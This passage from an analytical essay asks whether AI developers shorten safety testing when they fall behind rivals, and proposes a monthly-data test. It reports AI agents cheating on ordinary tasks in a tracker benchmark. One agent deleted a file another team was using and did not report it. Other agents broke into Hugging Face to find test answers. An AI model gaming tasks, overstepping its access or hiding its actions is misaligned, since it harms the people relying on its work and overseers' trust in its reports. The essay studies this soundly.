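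Google had been slower to document its models in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March, and Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that it still had no model card, although Google said it had tested the model before release. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) appeared in the same month as the model. Documentation therefore became faster even though Google had fallen to tenth place in September 2026, whereas we would expect it to become slower if shortfalls made Google neglect safety. But new legal requirements in California and the European Union may explain the improvement, and Google could publish a report promptly after only brief testing.

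The other Gemini 4 models are harder to judge because Google released all four within 36 days. A spokesperson had told Fortune in 2025 that the company would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. An AI governance expert objected that versions adapted for uses such as coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original. A company that tested the first model in a family thoroughly and the rest lightly would have good documentation and still be rushing. It is unknown whether Google did this, but the risk would be greatest in the weeks when it was regaining the lead rather than the months when it was behind.

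### Did self-improvement help Google catch up?

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating parts of the work. Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that Google credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

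On November 29, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that self-improvement was a major factor in DeepMind's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he also linked it to DeepMind's faster releases.

Both accounts could be right. Three of the four Gemini 4 models came out after Argon, and self-improvement may have become more useful in the meantime. AI could also improve the models without greatly speeding up the whole research process. But the accounts served different purposes. Google's safety framework treats AI that speeds up AI research as a possible source of severe harm, so a finding of rapid acceleration could have obliged the company to add safeguards. A chief executive giving a newspaper interview has good reason to make his methods sound advanced.

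The October explanation would make the recovery look less like a winning gamble and more like a large company fixing its weak points with money and new management, while the November explanation would give Brin's bet more credit. Judging the bet would require comparing Google's progress with what would have happened without it, and neither account does this.

### Did leaders relax?

The behavioral theory also predicts that a company performing above its target will search less. Google may be an example. It led the Artificial Analysis index in November 2025 and again in February 2026, then went more than seven months without releasing another model above the Flash class.

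Two of the people who spoke to Cai said that a shortage of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left fewer resources for areas such as coding. Four said that bureaucracy slowed Google's releases, and none blamed complacency. A complacent company leaves capacity unused, but by these accounts Google had too little and couldn't agree how to divide it. This is evidence for the part of Cyert and March's theory about unresolved conflict, and against the idea that success made Google search less.

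Insiders may not be the best judges of complacency, though, because it consists largely of projects that nobody proposed. If Google's managers were satisfied with their rankings, they could have accepted a poor division of chips for longer than they would have after a bad result.

Anthropic is a better counterexample. It pulled ahead in the spring of 2026, a period covered by METR's estimate that its research pace had doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the doubling is relative to progress between March 2024 and October 2025, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is hard to reconcile with Greve's finding that shipbuilders quickly cut back on change when they did well.

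A company can progress faster without increasing its research effort. If AI tools made each researcher 2.5 times as productive, the company could cut its effort by a fifth and still progress twice as fast. Separating effort from productivity would require internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers go faster.

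Leaders may also have too little time to relax, since another developer can overtake them within a day. A leader that aims to beat its own last result may not have met its target even when it is ahead of everyone else. A leader that optimizes rather than aiming for a target would also continue its research if AI made research cheaper.

### Cheating rates as a sign of safety margin

Outsiders can't see how long a developer tested its model, but they can test the model themselves. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software. It deleted a large file that another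 team was still using and didn't report it.

Most of the rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results. It also mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously, which is one reason to treat cheating as a safety problem.

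| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which might suggest that leaders keep wider safety margins than laggards. Google's results also seem to fit this pattern. It released Gemini 3.8 Flash when its best model ranked tenth, and Neon 11 weeks later, when it was close to the top.

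But Flash is a small model and Neon is a larger one. A more capable model may cheat less because it can finish more of the tasks honestly. Developers that fell behind would then tend to have models that cheat more, even if none of them had cut any tests.

OpenAI's low rate may reflect the safety goal it had most recently missed more than its position in the race. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, which is an extreme form of cheating. After that accident, OpenAI had good reason to train its next models not to cheat.

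Cheating rates also depend on the tasks and on what the agent's instructions forbid. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, but four models cheated more when told not to. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

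A comparison of several companies at one time cannot separate the effect of their position in the race from the effects of other differences, such as model size and training methods. Gray Swan's tracker will become more useful if it runs for several years, because researchers could then see how one developer's rate changes as the developer gains and loses the lead.

### What the press leaves out

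Much of the Google story comes from anonymous sources. A single source described Brin's April speech, and Google declined to answer Reuters's questions about his recent involvement. People who are unhappy or have just left may be more willing to talk, and they may blame decisions they had opposed. When Google unveiled Argon, Bloomberg reported that some employees had found it disappointing in internal tests. Google called the report inaccurate, and that same day Artificial Analysis rated Argon level with GPT-6 Astra. The employees could still have been right about how Argon performed in their own work.

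A more serious problem is that reporters write about emergencies and not about ordinary months. If six developers are competing, five are behind the leader at any time, which adds up to about 120 developer-months over 2025 and 2026. The Meta, OpenAI and Google cases account for four responses. Even if each lasted several months, most of the time developers were behind passed without a reported emergency. They may have carried on as before, or responded in ways too routine to be leaked. Studying only the emergencies will therefore overstate how strongly developers react to falling behind.

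### A better test

A better test would record every developer's position and conduct each month, whether or not anything dramatic happened. It would need five measures.

| Measure | Where to find it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the best rival | Scores on one fixed set of tests | Tests become saturated |
| Gap to the developer's own trend | The same scores over the past year | Few major models each year |
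| Time between releases | Public announcements | Canceled models leave no release date |
| Testing time | Dates when testers received the model | Companies rarely publish them |
| Delay before safety documentation | Dated reports and model cards | A prompt report may be a poor one |

A researcher could then estimate how testing time depends on both gaps:

T = a + b + cG + dH + error

T is the number of weeks of testing before a developer's next release, G is how many points the developer is behind its best rival, and H is how many points it is below its own trend. The term a is the developer's usual testing time, so the formula compares each developer with itself. The term b covers anything that affects every developer in the same month, like a new law.

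If c is negative, developers test for less time when they are further behind, which both theories allow. The value of d is more informative. If d is −0.3, a developer 5 points below its own trend would test for a week and a half less than usual, even if its rivals were no further ahead. That would favor the behavioral theory, unless the bad result had changed the developer's view of its chances. The same formula would work with spending on unproven methods in place of T, if developers disclosed that spending.

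Changes to an index, like the one that widened Google's gap to OpenAI in October 2026, offer an even cleaner comparison. If developers that lose points because of such a change shorten their next tests, and those that gain points don't, their targets probably affect how long they test. A researcher would need more than one such change, and would have to check that customers had not also switched developers.

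The records should include models that were never released. Mills reports that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because of security problems. A list of releases would show only a longer gap between models, which could look like a leader relaxing when the company had decided that a model was unsafe. Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because it was unhappy with the model's performance, so counting that delay as extra safety testing would be the opposite mistake.

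Some of the data already exist. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how eight developers tested their models for dangerous abilities. It notes, for example, that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the same version it released. Google DeepMind publishes the date of each version of its safety framework. Version 3.1 came out on April 17, 2026, the same month as Brin's speech, but finding out whether the rules became looser or stricter would require comparing the texts.

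Two years of monthly records for six developers would give 144 observations. The smallest correlation a researcher could reliably detect with that many is about 0.23, more than twice the strongest average correlation that Verver and colleagues found in other industries. The real precision would be lower, because a developer that releases nothing for five months does not provide five independent observations. The test could therefore detect a strong tendency to cut safety testing after a shortfall, but it would probably miss a weak one.
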